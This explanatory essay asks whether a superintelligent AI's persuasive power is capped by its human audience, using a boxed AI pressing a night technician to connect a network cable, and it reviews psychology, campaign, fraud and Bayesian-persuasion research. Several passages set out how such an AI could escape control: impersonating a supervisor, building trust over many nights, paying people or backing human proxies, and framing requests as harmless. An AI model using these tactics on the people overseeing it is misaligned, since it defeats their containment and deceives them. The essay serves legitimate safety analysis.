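# Is a superintelligent AI's power to persuade limited by its human audience?

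## What is the argument that the audience, not the AI's intelligence, sets the limit?

Superpersuasion is the hypothetical ability of advanced AI systems to persuade people clearly better than the most effective humans can. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force. Payment and threats are separate methods, though a real persuader may also use them. The term does not imply that a system could persuade anyone of anything. Most discussion of it concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. Writers disagree about whether such a system's influence over people would keep growing with its intelligence. Some expect it to be able to talk nearly anyone into nearly anything. Others argue that the audience sets a limit on persuasion, and that greater intelligence only brings the system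 closer to that limit.

Scenarios in which an AI takes power from humans often depend on persuasion, because a program on a server at first needs people to act for it. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who doubts such scenarios, describes them in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). The machine persuades people to give it access to factories, make custom DNA or connect it to the internet.

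### A request through a text window

Suppose a company keeps a very capable AI on a computer with no network connection. The AI can communicate only by text, with a technician who works an eight-hour night shift. It is trying to get her to plug in a network cable. Her instructions forbid this, and she would normally refuse.

The AI is the sender and the technician is the receiver. The channel is the route by which a message arrives, together with the identity it appears to come from. Here it is a chat window that she knows belongs to the AI. Channel trust is how likely she thinks it is that messages from a given channel are true and well meant. She would probably treat the same sentence differently in an email from her supervisor, because she would trust that channel more. Credulity is how readily she accepts a claim, given its content and source. Screening is her habit of ignoring, doubting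 or reporting messages that seem odd. The audience limit is the most influence that any sender, however intelligent, could have on her through this chat window in this one shift.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, put the two opposing intuitions about such a case into a short dialogue. One speaker is sure that nothing on a screen could persuade him, since "I can always just say no." The other answers that a transhuman mind would make him want to let it out, and that however good the box is, "Humans are not secure." The speakers are partly addressing different questions. The technician can certainly refuse, but the audience limit concerns only whether she will refuse after eight hours of messages.

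### The four premises

The case for a limit in the audience rests on four premises.

1. The input premise: an AI acts on people only through inputs, meaning the words, sounds and images that reach them.
2. The screening premise: people ignore, doubt or report inputs that seem weird.
3. The trust premise: what gets past screening works only as far as the receiver's credulity and channel trust allow.
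4. The search premise: greater intelligence finds the best acceptable message, but it does not enlarge the set of acceptable messages.

A little notation makes the reasoning easier to check. Take every message that the window could carry in one shift, and let A be the set of those that survive the technician's screening. For each message m in A, let e(m) be the chance that she plugs in the cable after reading it. Her credulity and channel trust determine that number. The audience limit is then

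L = the largest value of e(m) for any m in A.

A highly intelligent sender finds the message with the highest e(m), while a less intelligent one picks a message with a lower e(m). Neither can exceed L, which is defined without reference to the sender.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known short version of this argument in a 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. His host, Rob Wiblin, had just granted that even the smartest manipulator can do only so much, but added that nobody knows where the limits lie. Caplan replied that he was confident the greatest intelligence in the universe could not put together ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 strings of ten, far too many for anyone to check, and Caplan's claim covers all of them. If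 he is right that none of them would work, greater intelligence would not help an AI find one that does.

That argument is persuasive for the case Caplan chose, and Wiblin agreed with it immediately, but the case involved a very short message, an extreme act and a listener on his guard. Earlier in the same interview, when the two discussed the news, Caplan said he thought it very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a heavily biased source for a long time without picking up its outlook, even when the person knows about the bias. So he seems to think L is close to zero for ten words and much higher for years of daily exposure. A statement of the audience limit therefore means very little unless it includes the time available.

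A more general version of the argument is that what a mind can achieve depends on its intelligence, the information it receives and the actions open to it. A large enough handicap in information or actions can cancel any advantage in intelligence. The usual illustration is a far superhuman chess program that loses to a mediocre human because it may use only half its pieces. On this view, an AI that has only 500 words to make someone commit a murder is similarly handicapped, while an AI with legs and a gun would not be limited in the same way. Five minutes of conversation would be enough to convince someone that 2 + 2 = 4, but far too little to convince the same person to kill a grandparent.

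The chess analogy shows that a handicap can make a superior intelligence lose, but not how large a handicap it is to communicate only by text. The same program still wins easily when it starts one pawn down. The two sides disagree about whether being limited to a chat with a technician is a small handicap, like a missing pawn, or a large one, like missing half the pieces.

### Cats, robes and strange happenings

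Cegłowski makes a similar argument in an earlier talk on Idle Words. Stephen Hawking, he observed, was one of the most brilliant people alive and could have modelled his cat's behaviour in detail, but he had no way to talk the cat into its carrier if it did not want to go. A new AI on a server would be in a similar position, since it would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. In both cases, the enormous gap in intelligence does not help the speaker persuade, because of what the listener is like.

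The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied the next year. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that humans are far more social than cats and routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so speech or text alone is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail them. This is a good reply, and it bears mainly on the trust premise. Almost nothing anyone says changes what a cat does, so L is near zero for a cat whoever is speaking. A technician is useful because she changes what she does when someone gives her a good reason, and a sender can use that to influence her. The reply doesn't rule out a ceiling, but it gives a reason to think that the ceiling is much higher for humans than for cats.

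Cegłowski also made an early argument similar to the screening premise. In his example, visitors in funny robes come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour they have made an ironclad case, and the householder has never believed anything so firmly. Yet they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the householder's experience points to a cult. Cegłowski called this the outside view, which ignores the content of an argument and looks at its form and context. He supported it with an observation from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found each crackpot history utterly convincing, then found the rebuttal equally convincing, and concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such arguments. For someone in that position, screening by appearance is a sensible defence, and it works best against people who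 argue better than he does. Cegłowski was writing about people who warn about AI, not about messages from an AI, but the same rule could easily be applied to those messages.

MIRI objected to the rule itself. It replied that once someone has heard a person's actual arguments, whether that person looked like a crank should count for little. It added that those who bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier people had wrongly thought they could fly lost their money. Both sides identify a real risk. The technician will ignore a true fire warning that sounds bizarre if she judges by form alone, but judging only by content lets a sender that argues better than she does lead her to any conclusion it likes. Screening by form also catches only what looks odd, so it would have missed the cultists if they hadn't worn robes.

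The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* reports a broader version of the premise, which its author heard from an opponent in a debate. On that view, there is something like an efficient market for power. A computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next, but people adapt to new exploits, and even to strange events they cannot explain, and society pushes back. Screening is then done by everyone around the receiver rather than by her alone, so although our technician may be taken in, her colleague on the day shift notices the cable.

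### A person who had decided to say no

An informal experiment shows why payment needs a separate name from persuasion. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, the newsletter writer for the play-money prediction site Manifold Markets describes opening a market on the site and inviting users to persuade the writer to resolve it "YES". The writer promised to try very hard to resolve it "NO", and would have put the chance of doing so at about 80%. A couple of hundred traders joined in, and over a month they tried bad ratings, cat pictures, daily letters and one user's threat to cut off his own toes. The last day brought about $4,000 in pledges to charity, and the writer resolved the market "YES". A persistent trader's side bet with his son, which had made the matter personal, was among the things that weighed most.

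The author roughly defines superhuman persuasion as getting people to do what they have deliberately decided not to do. A crowd of ordinary people managed something like this here, but much of their success depended on money. The author accepted this, and noted that an AI that buys a small concession for a few thousand dollars has shown only that it has the money. Under the four premises, an offer of money is an input like any other and easily passes screening, but it also supplies a reason that words alone could not. A low audience limit is therefore less comforting if the AI has money, because the AI can get past a limit that holds for persuasion alone.

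The author also concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", because the harder one side pushed for "YES", the more effort the other side put into "NO". A commenter disagreed, citing peer pressure, where each person who tells you to drink makes the next one more likely to join in. I don't think one volunteer with trivial stakes can settle this, but the case does raise the question of whether anyone is arguing back, which the premises leave out.

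### How rare is great persuasive talent?

The premises don't establish how high the limit on persuasion is, so sceptics look for a hint in the human record, where they find surprisingly little evidence of a general power to persuade. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, but it is hard to name anyone who did it repeatedly in different political systems, as a portable skill would allow. Many charismatic leaders seem to have been the right person at the right moment. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple owed much to their fear for their sick son, and stronger-willed people around them ended it by murdering Rasputin. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. Salespeople train for the job, but beyond a fairly low level of skill their results depend chiefly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

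These examples rest on the idea that domains have different skill ceilings. The ceiling is very low in tic-tac-toe, moderately high in medicine and law, and so high in chess and mathematics that a tiny group dominates everyone else. Domains with the highest ceilings tend to be formal systems with clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise. Persuasion has none of these features, and its targets resist. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a task can leave little room above human performance either because humans already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence cannot be very good at it. Sceptics think persuasion is limited for the second reason. If a listener's reaction depends on her mood, her last conversation and many other things the persuader cannot see, extra intelligence gives the persuader little advantage.

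In a related argument from evolution, a commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that persuading other humans has long affected reproductive success, so the human mind is already well optimised for it, far more than for mathematics. If so, superhuman mathematics should come long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter then wavered, because language models already seemed fairly persuasive.

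The shortage of human geniuses at persuasion is weaker evidence for a low ceiling than it looks, because it fits equally well with a high ceiling that no human has come near. Cegłowski himself granted on Idle Words that minds could exceed ours, remarking that people who have seen only cheetahs might suppose that nothing could run faster, until someone builds a motorcycle. Sceptics can answer that the noise is in the audience and would hamper a machine just as much. That answer is stronger for speeches to a crowd than for private conversation, where the speaker can ask questions and adjust. The point about sales even favours the machine, because if success comes from finding the right people and trying often, software that talks to millions has an advantage that no salesman ever had.

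### Levels of persuasive power

People who argue about "superpersuasion" often have very different abilities in mind. These abilities can be sorted into five ascending levels, with the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the persuader can do | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of some things, such as a well-supported idea, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | Chatbots already do this | People know that it is a program and can close the laptop |
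| 2. Ordinary human | Match someone close to you who really wants something, or the best car salesman in town | Most humans put very little of their time into learning persuasion | Humans trade favours, company and status, and software has few of these to give |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give people entirely new goals, up to devoting their lives to a cause | A few humans have done it, and a reliable adviser gains authority | The situation, and a poster on every street corner, may do most of the work |
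| 4a. Charismatic leader, multiplied | Do the same to very many people at once, with a tailored approach to each and one common goal | Software copies and tailors cheaply | It needs access to all those people, and tailoring beyond a hundred or so types may add little |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they cannot follow | People do sometimes act out of character | Hypnotists need willing subjects |
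| 5. Arbitrary control | Produce any action of which the body is capable | Some brain state precedes every action | Brains may be too chaotic, and words and sounds too narrow a way in |

A sceptic can accept everything up to 4a and still find the rest very surprising. At level 4a, nobody in the audience is more persuadable than before, but the total effect can still exceed anything that a human leader has achieved. This is possible because the audience limit applies to one person and one channel, while power over a society depends on the combined effect across all people and channels.

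### Three conclusions that need separating

People draw three conclusions from the four premises. The weakest is that some limit exists. A stronger one is that the limit is close to what the best human persuaders can achieve. The third, which matters most for policy, is that the limit is low enough to keep people safe.

A limit must exist because only finitely many messages fit through a text window in one shift. Each message gives some chance that the technician plugs in the cable, and a finite list of chances has a largest member. But this proves little, because a limit would exist even if some message were certain to work and L were 100%.

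This reasoning applies less well to a long exchange, because messages can change how the receiver treats later messages. Suppose the AI correctly warns the technician of a failing disk, then does the same on thirty more nights. By the end she acts on warnings that she would have ignored at the start. The sender has enlarged the set A, which the search premise rules out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician in this position, whose AI gives him a run of surprisingly good advice before it turns him against a trusted adviser. Letting A contain whole conversations instead of single messages repairs the argument. A maximum still exists, since the number of possible conversations in a month is also finite, but it may be far above the maximum for one night.

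The premises don't show that the limit, L, is close to what the best human persuader can achieve. Showing that would take outside evidence. Suppose the most skilled human negotiator could get the technician to plug in the cable on 5% of nights. L could then be 6% or 90%, and the premises would hold either way: the AI acts only through inputs, the technician screens out the weird ones, her trust determines how she responds to the rest, and intelligence only helps the AI search among possible inputs.

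Even if an AI could persuade no better than the best humans, that limit alone would not make it safe. The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* answers a debate opponent by pointing to dictators, who have taken over states with only human powers of persuasion. It argues that an AI could choose several human proxies and back those who make progress. One objection is that Lenin and Bonaparte were lucky in their times. The essay replies that an AI can wait for the right moment and support several people at once, though this doesn't show that such a plan would work.

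Small chances also add up. If each of 300 people has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. That figure can fall a great deal if people report the attempt. Suppose each approach has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a report that ends the whole attempt. The sender then succeeds before the first report only about one time in six, however many people it can reach. So with the same limit on each person, the defence could be almost certain to fail or have fairly good odds of holding, depending on what happens after a refusal.

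Caplan's interview with 80,000 Hours shows how easily the conclusions can be confused. Wiblin accepted the remark about ten words, then raised a worry that doesn't depend on superpersuasion, that AI systems merely as capable as competent humans could copy themselves until they vastly outnumber us. Caplan wasn't worried by that either, because he thought people would build the machines to serve human ends and would keep a way to switch them off. His sense of safety therefore rests mainly on control over the machines and little on the limits of words.

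### Which evidence bears on which premise

Whether the input premise holds depends on how the system is engineered. It holds almost by construction for the technician's window, but most deployed systems have other ways to act. MIRI listed what an AI could do with only an internet connection: trade stocks, open an email account, hire freelancers, telephone people, rent computers and copy its own code. Some of these still work by giving people inputs, along with payment. Others need no one's agreement, so the audience limit doesn't apply to them.

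Studies of how people judge claims and sources are evidence about the screening premise, as are records of how employees respond to fraudulent messages, including how many report them. The important cases are harmful messages that look ordinary, since everyone can easily agree about strange ones. For the trust premise, the useful experiments either keep the message the same and change the apparent sender, or follow the same receivers long enough to see whether their trust grows.

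Testing the search premise requires comparing increasingly capable models over time, along with skilled humans, using the same kind of audience and the same channel. If the persuasive effect stopped rising while the models kept improving, that would be evidence for a nearby ceiling, though the effect could also level off because developers had not trained their models to persuade. If it kept rising past what the best humans achieve, the ceiling for that audience and channel would have to be higher still.

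## How do people decide what and whom to believe?

The screening and trust premises are claims about human psychology, and researchers studied them long before chatbots could argue. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the most developed account. Epistemic vigilance is a set of mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation, whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. The term covers both how people screen out odd messages and how they treat messages that look ordinary.

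### How a person checks a claim

Suppose the technician reads in the chat window that the cooling has failed and that the servers will overheat unless she plugs in the network cable. To understand the message, she has to draw on some of what she knows about the cooling system and the servers. Sperber and colleagues think her mind begins checking the claim by comparing it with those few beliefs, since comparing it with everything she believes would take far too long.

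If the claim conflicts with those beliefs and she distrusts the source, she can simply reject the claim. If she trusts the source and holds her own belief only weakly, she corrects the belief. For example, someone who had guessed that a man was in his early twenties would change her mind when he told her he was 29. If she is confident in both the source and her own belief, she has to become less confident in one of them, which usually takes deliberate thought.

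A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree, so she mentions only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept that fact and draw the conclusion himself. Arguments therefore let a speaker persuade a listener who would have rejected the bare claim, and the listener's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones protects him. For the trust premise, this means that low channel trust does not by itself reduce the audience limit to zero. The AI could point the technician to a thermometer she can read herself and let her work out the rest.

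People also judge the source. A reliable informant must be competent, which means having true information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Such fine judgements take effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for either a tenth of a second or as long as they liked. The trustworthiness ratings from the two conditions correlated at 0.73.

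People find it hard to spot lies from the way a speaker behaves, even when they are trained observers and even when the liar is three years old. To judge a speaker's goodwill, listeners therefore have to rely largely on what they know about the speaker's interests and past record, and an unfamiliar sender on the internet can hide both.

### Why evolution would favour resistance

In the evolutionary argument, listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect, and a falsehood will sometimes produce it better. If listeners believed everything, speakers with different interests could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since humans communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that people adjust their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average, and that vigilance evolved together with the ability to communicate.

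*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that our ancestors would have benefited both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. It concludes that we shouldn't expect to find easy ways to make people change important actions after a short interaction with someone they have no reason to trust. The essay cites MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, as an attempt that had little success, but adds that the programme may not have been carefully run.

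The argument applies to short contact with untrusted parties, and it weakens when either condition changes. People who resisted a partner or close friend as firmly as a stranger would have been worse off, because people depend on what their friends tell them. The essay therefore predicts that friends and partners influence people's views much more, although good data are hard to get. This is one reason to treat long relationships with AI systems separately. Evolution also could not have prepared people for a sender that can hold a million private conversations at once.

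Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, developed the case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He calls the system "open vigilance" because it evolved to let useful information in as well as to keep bad information out. According to *open vigilance*, a set of online notes on the idea, he holds that people more often distrust something they should have believed (an error of omission) than trust something they should have doubted (an error of commission). On this view, a persuader's main problem is getting stubborn people to change their minds.

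Mercier compares how often people make each kind of error, not how much harm each error does. Someone who wrongly dismisses a hundred pieces of good advice and then wrongly believes one caller who says he is from her bank fits Mercier's pattern, but she can still lose her savings. The technician's case is similar because she only has to plug in the cable once.

### What campaigns achieve with strangers

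Political campaigns spend heavily on changing strangers' minds, and researchers can test whether this works by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, telephone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine new ones they ran with a national canvassing organisation. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero in both the earlier and the new experiments. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before the vote wins over about one voter in 800.

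Kalla and Broockman attribute this result to the situation in which the message arrives. In a general election, most people can already decide how to vote from the party label. By the last weeks, they have also heard the arguments from the news and taken what they wanted from them. A common explanation for weak campaign effects, that the two sides cancel each other out, can't account for this result, because the opposing campaign couldn't know which voters were in the control group and so reached both groups alike.

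The exceptions support this explanation. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow, campaign contact changed votes. Contact many months before a general election also seemed to work when researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect faded before election day. The zero effect therefore applies to one more message sent to people who have already heard many. We can infer less from it about a source that reaches people first or keeps coming back.

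Perhaps average effects are small because each message works very well on a few people and badly on the rest. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, looked for this in 59 experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 or 2,000 Americans in each of 29 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch real campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked for their views. They tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people in total.

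The advertisements moved people's opinion of the targeted candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. One of the four formal tests for variation rejected uniform effects, so the advertisements were not all equally effective, but the differences were small. An *Errata* note later corrected eight errors in the article without changing its conclusions.

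The pattern does not seem limited to surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field test of advertisements that drew more than 1.1 million impressions, and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the precincts that received them.

The audience limit is the best result any sender could achieve, but these experiments mostly measure the average effect of scripted conversations and short videos. The advertising study comes closer to measuring the limit, because professional teams with every reason to find a powerful message produced 49 different advertisements, and none was much more persuasive than the others. This is some evidence that better wording gains little on this subject. But the advertisements are a tiny and rather similar sample of everything a sender could say, and viewers can't tell a video what worries them and get an answer.

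### Conversations that worked

Kalla and Broockman also found an important exception to their pessimism. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* mentions their earlier study of doorstep conversations about LGBTQ rights, which had large and lasting effects. In this method, known as deep canvassing, the voter does much of the talking. The canvasser asks about times when other people judged the voter harshly, listens, and invites a comparison with the experiences of the people under discussion. In the experiment, published in 2016, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters in South Florida for about ten minutes each. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months.

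The canvassers were strangers who talked to voters for only ten minutes, so this result goes against a simple reading of the evolutionary argument. It is easier to reconcile with the account of vigilance, because a voter who recalls her own experience starts from a premise she already believes and has less need to trust the canvasser. Attitudes to a group of people also differ from the choice between two party candidates, so nobody should expect the method to swing a presidential election. Still, the same population that ignored one kind of conversation responded to another, and a skilled conversational AI could presumably learn to hold the second kind.

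A persuader can also gain by choosing to talk to people who are easier to persuade. Kalla and Broockman's *what campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* describes how the canvassing group Working America ran large field experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters were open to persuasion. In one state, using the results to choose voters won the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polls, experience and intuition.

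### The same text from a friend

Testing the trust premise requires changing only the sender of a message, and an experiment in the 2018 US midterm elections came fairly close to doing this. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, analysed data from Outvote, a mobile app that helps people text their friends reminders to vote. Users queued contacts to text, and the app secretly skipped each contact with a probability of 5%. The researchers then compared the voting records of the skipped contacts with those of the rest.

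Only 29% of the treatment group received a text, because users often gave up before the end of the queue, and 13% of the control group received one because users added them again. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who received a text only because the app hadn't skipped them. A friend's text raised turnout in this group by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3), which is among the largest effects reported for such reminders.

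The friends had written hardly any of the messages. About 98% were a default text or a minor variation on it, such as an added emoticon, and the most common text came from the nonprofit Vote.org. In the same election, Vote.org took part in an experiment in which about 7.1 million people got either its texts or no text. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, those texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. Even the bottom of the range for texts from friends is almost five times as high.

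Comparing the two experiments suggests that an existing relationship can matter far more than wording. An AI that can't improve a message might still get a much better result by having a friend send it. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments were separate and their participants differed. For example, app users chose which friends to contact. Most people also already approve of voting, so a reminder doesn't have to change any beliefs, and a friend may ask afterwards whether they voted.

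### Fraud, cults, conversion and propaganda

This resistance to persuasion seems hard to reconcile with history. Swindlers empty bank accounts, cult members give up their families, and governments have persuaded whole populations to support terrible wars. Such cases may show that a skilled persuader can defeat vigilance, but they may also show that the victims wanted to believe, that they had no access to other sources, or that the persuader picked people who were easy to deceive.

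Email fraud depends heavily on picking the right people. In a 2012 paper, the security researcher Cormac Herley asked why scammers so often tell an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria, when everyone has heard of that trick. He argued that sending the first email takes almost no effort, while corresponding for weeks with someone who later backs out takes a lot. An absurd story drives sceptical people away at once, leaving the few who are most likely to pay. The scammer needs hardly any persuasive skill, and the story would fail on nearly everyone. This is less reassuring about AI, because software can easily correspond with everyone who answers, so it could tell a plausible story and have no reason to drive the sceptics away.

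Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, worked differently. His clients included banks and experienced investors, many of whom came to him through people they knew. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and his fund appeared to earn steady returns for years. His clients did check his competence and goodwill, but they reached the wrong conclusion. According to Sperber and colleagues, this can happen when people who can't assess someone themselves accept that person's reputation because others accept it, although those others may have had no better evidence. Madoff had some skill, but he used much of it to look reliable over a long period, and any one conversation with him probably mattered little.

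Cults are less efficient at recruiting than people often assume. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church in Britain for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Roughly nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join, and most of those who joined left within about two years. Attendees had already agreed to give up several days, so they were probably more open to the message than the general public.

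Isolation may help a group keep members more than it helps to recruit them. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, a post by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, describes a group of believers who do not welcome dissenters. Even a neutral observer had great difficulty getting interviews or entering officially public meetings. Boyer thinks that people in such groups have moved from their usual vigilance to a kind of recklessness. The 2010 paper suggests one way this could happen. People are better at finding reasons for their own view than against it, which does little harm while others disagree with them. When everyone in the room agrees, the same habit pushes the group towards more extreme positions. Isolation may therefore explain some of what looks like the persuader's skill, but a skilled persuader can also isolate a person by giving her reasons to stop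 listening to her friends.

Religious conversion depends strongly on personal ties. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge reported in 1980 that when Mormon missionaries called on strangers, about one call in a thousand led to a conversion. When the first meeting was in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about one in two did. Much of that gap must come from selection, since a person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is usually interested already. But the missionaries and their doctrine were the same in both cases.

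Sperber and colleagues point out that many religious statements would fail an ordinary check against a person's other beliefs. Rejecting these statements would mean doubting a respected authority, so believers often accept them and leave their exact meaning to the authority. They may care more about sharing the belief with their group than about whether it is true. Religious conversion is therefore weaker evidence that people are gullible about facts. But it can still change what people do, as when a convert gives up her career for a doctrine she only half understands.

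Propaganda seems to work best on people who already lean towards its message. In a 2015 study of radio and the rise of the Nazis, Maja Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis controlled German radio, antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where it had been rare. The regime had also silenced its opponents, so listeners heard little on the other side.

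In wartime, the people around a listener can also make persuasion harder. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz studied the morale of German soldiers in the Second World War and concluded in 1948 that Allied propaganda had little effect on a soldier while his unit held together, and that leaflets did more once it had broken up. In peacetime, according to *Risks from AI persuasion*, the measured effects of propaganda and misinformation tend to be around one or two percentage points of the vote, although most of the studies involved only minutes of television a week.

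In most of these cases, the persuader's choice of words mattered less than the victim's wishes, circumstances and the people around them. This supports Mercier's case against the idea that a clever speaker can talk anyone into anything. It is much weaker evidence that people are safe, because a capable persuader could look for people in such circumstances or create those circumstances.

### Are people more gullible than Mercier thinks?

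Some psychologists doubt that people are vigilant by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people first accept whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. They showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction interrupted the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true.

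Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This is a strong answer to the claim that people always believe first, but it also implies that people check very little when a claim seems unimportant. A sender could use that by making each step look too minor to check.

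The communication researcher Timothy Levine defends another version of the gullible view, which he calls truth-default theory. People assume that others are honest until something prompts suspicion, and this serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. The 2010 paper had already raised the objection to theories of this kind that people could hardly notice the prompts unless they were already vigilant. The paper compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we watch other people's movements without thinking about it and pay closer attention when someone behaves strangely.

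The two accounts differ over what goes on in the listener's mind, but they predict much the same response to a careful liar. On either account, the technician will probably accept a message that fits what she believes, appears to come from someone she trusts and gives no sign of bad faith. Low-level monitoring finds nothing wrong, and the default of trust stays in place. We can therefore learn little about how people respond to careful attempts, which matter most, from evidence that they reject most clumsy ones.

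Mercier's co-authors also give a reason not to extend his optimism to whole societies. In their view, vigilance works mainly in face-to-face dealings, where people can notice that two stories don't match or that several witnesses got their information from the same person. These problems are harder to see when a claim spreads through a large population. Ten acquaintances who repeat something they all read in one place can seem like ten separate confirmations. They write that individual vigilance does not stop "mistaken ideas, undeserved reputations and empty creeds" from spreading through whole populations, and they look to institutions such as courts and scientific peer review for better protection.

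All this makes it hard to treat a person's credulity as fixed. A voter who ignores a campaign leaflet may respond to a ten-minute conversation, and a reminder that has almost no effect when an organisation sends it may work well when a friend does. In the earlier notation, e(m) depends on who seems to be speaking, what else the receiver has heard and whether anyone nearby would object. The technician may be nearly impossible to persuade through a chat window she knows belongs to the AI, but fairly easy to persuade at four in the morning with a message that seems to come from her supervisor. A sender that can choose the person, the moment and the apparent speaker can therefore raise its chances of persuading someone a good deal without improving the wording of its message.

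## What can a listener's distrust guarantee in theory?

Real people check claims hastily and unevenly. Economists have worked out what a sender could achieve against a listener who makes no such mistakes, which shows how much distrust could protect someone at most. The listener in their models is a Bayesian, who assigns a probability to each claim and revises it by the rules of probability when evidence arrives. She also knows what the sender wants.

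### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the best-known model. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant whether or not he is guilty. The judge minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Before seeing any evidence, both put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

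Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The best investigation for him points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are guilty and convicts them all, even though she knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

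The judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. On average, listening to the prosecutor has made her verdicts neither more nor less accurate.

### A bound that leaves out the sender

The 60% follows from a general rule. Let μ be the receiver's prior, the probability she assigns to a claim before the sender says anything, and let p be her threshold, the probability at which she acts. Her belief may rise or fall when she hears the sender, but on average it must equal μ. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

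Now let a be the chance that she ends up acting. Her belief is at least p whenever she acts, and at least zero whenever she doesn't, so her average belief is at least a × p. Since that average is μ,

a × p ≤ μ, and therefore a ≤ μ / p.

For the judge, this gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%, so the prosecutor's blunt investigation is the best possible. The formula depends only on the judge's prior and her threshold, so even a superintelligent prosecutor would win at most 60% of the time against this judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't gain more in any other communication game, including games in which he may lie or withhold information.

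Suppose our technician thinks there is a 1% chance that plugging in the cable tonight would be the right thing to do, and would plug it in only if she became at least 50% confident. No AI could get her to do it on more than 2% of nights. The 1% already covers every possible reason for connecting the cable, so the AI can't exceed that limit by switching to a more convincing one. For an ideal reasoner, the search premise is therefore correct, and the audience limit is at most μ / p.

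The threshold matters as much as the prior, and it depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If wrongly connecting the cable would be 99 times as bad as wrongly leaving it out, her threshold is 99% and the bound is barely above 1%. If she sees connecting it as a minor breach of the rules that might save a room full of servers, her threshold could be 2%, and the bound rises to 50%. A sender therefore does better by asking for things that seem to do little harm if granted by mistake. The bound also covers only a single night, and small chances add up over many nights just as they do over many people.

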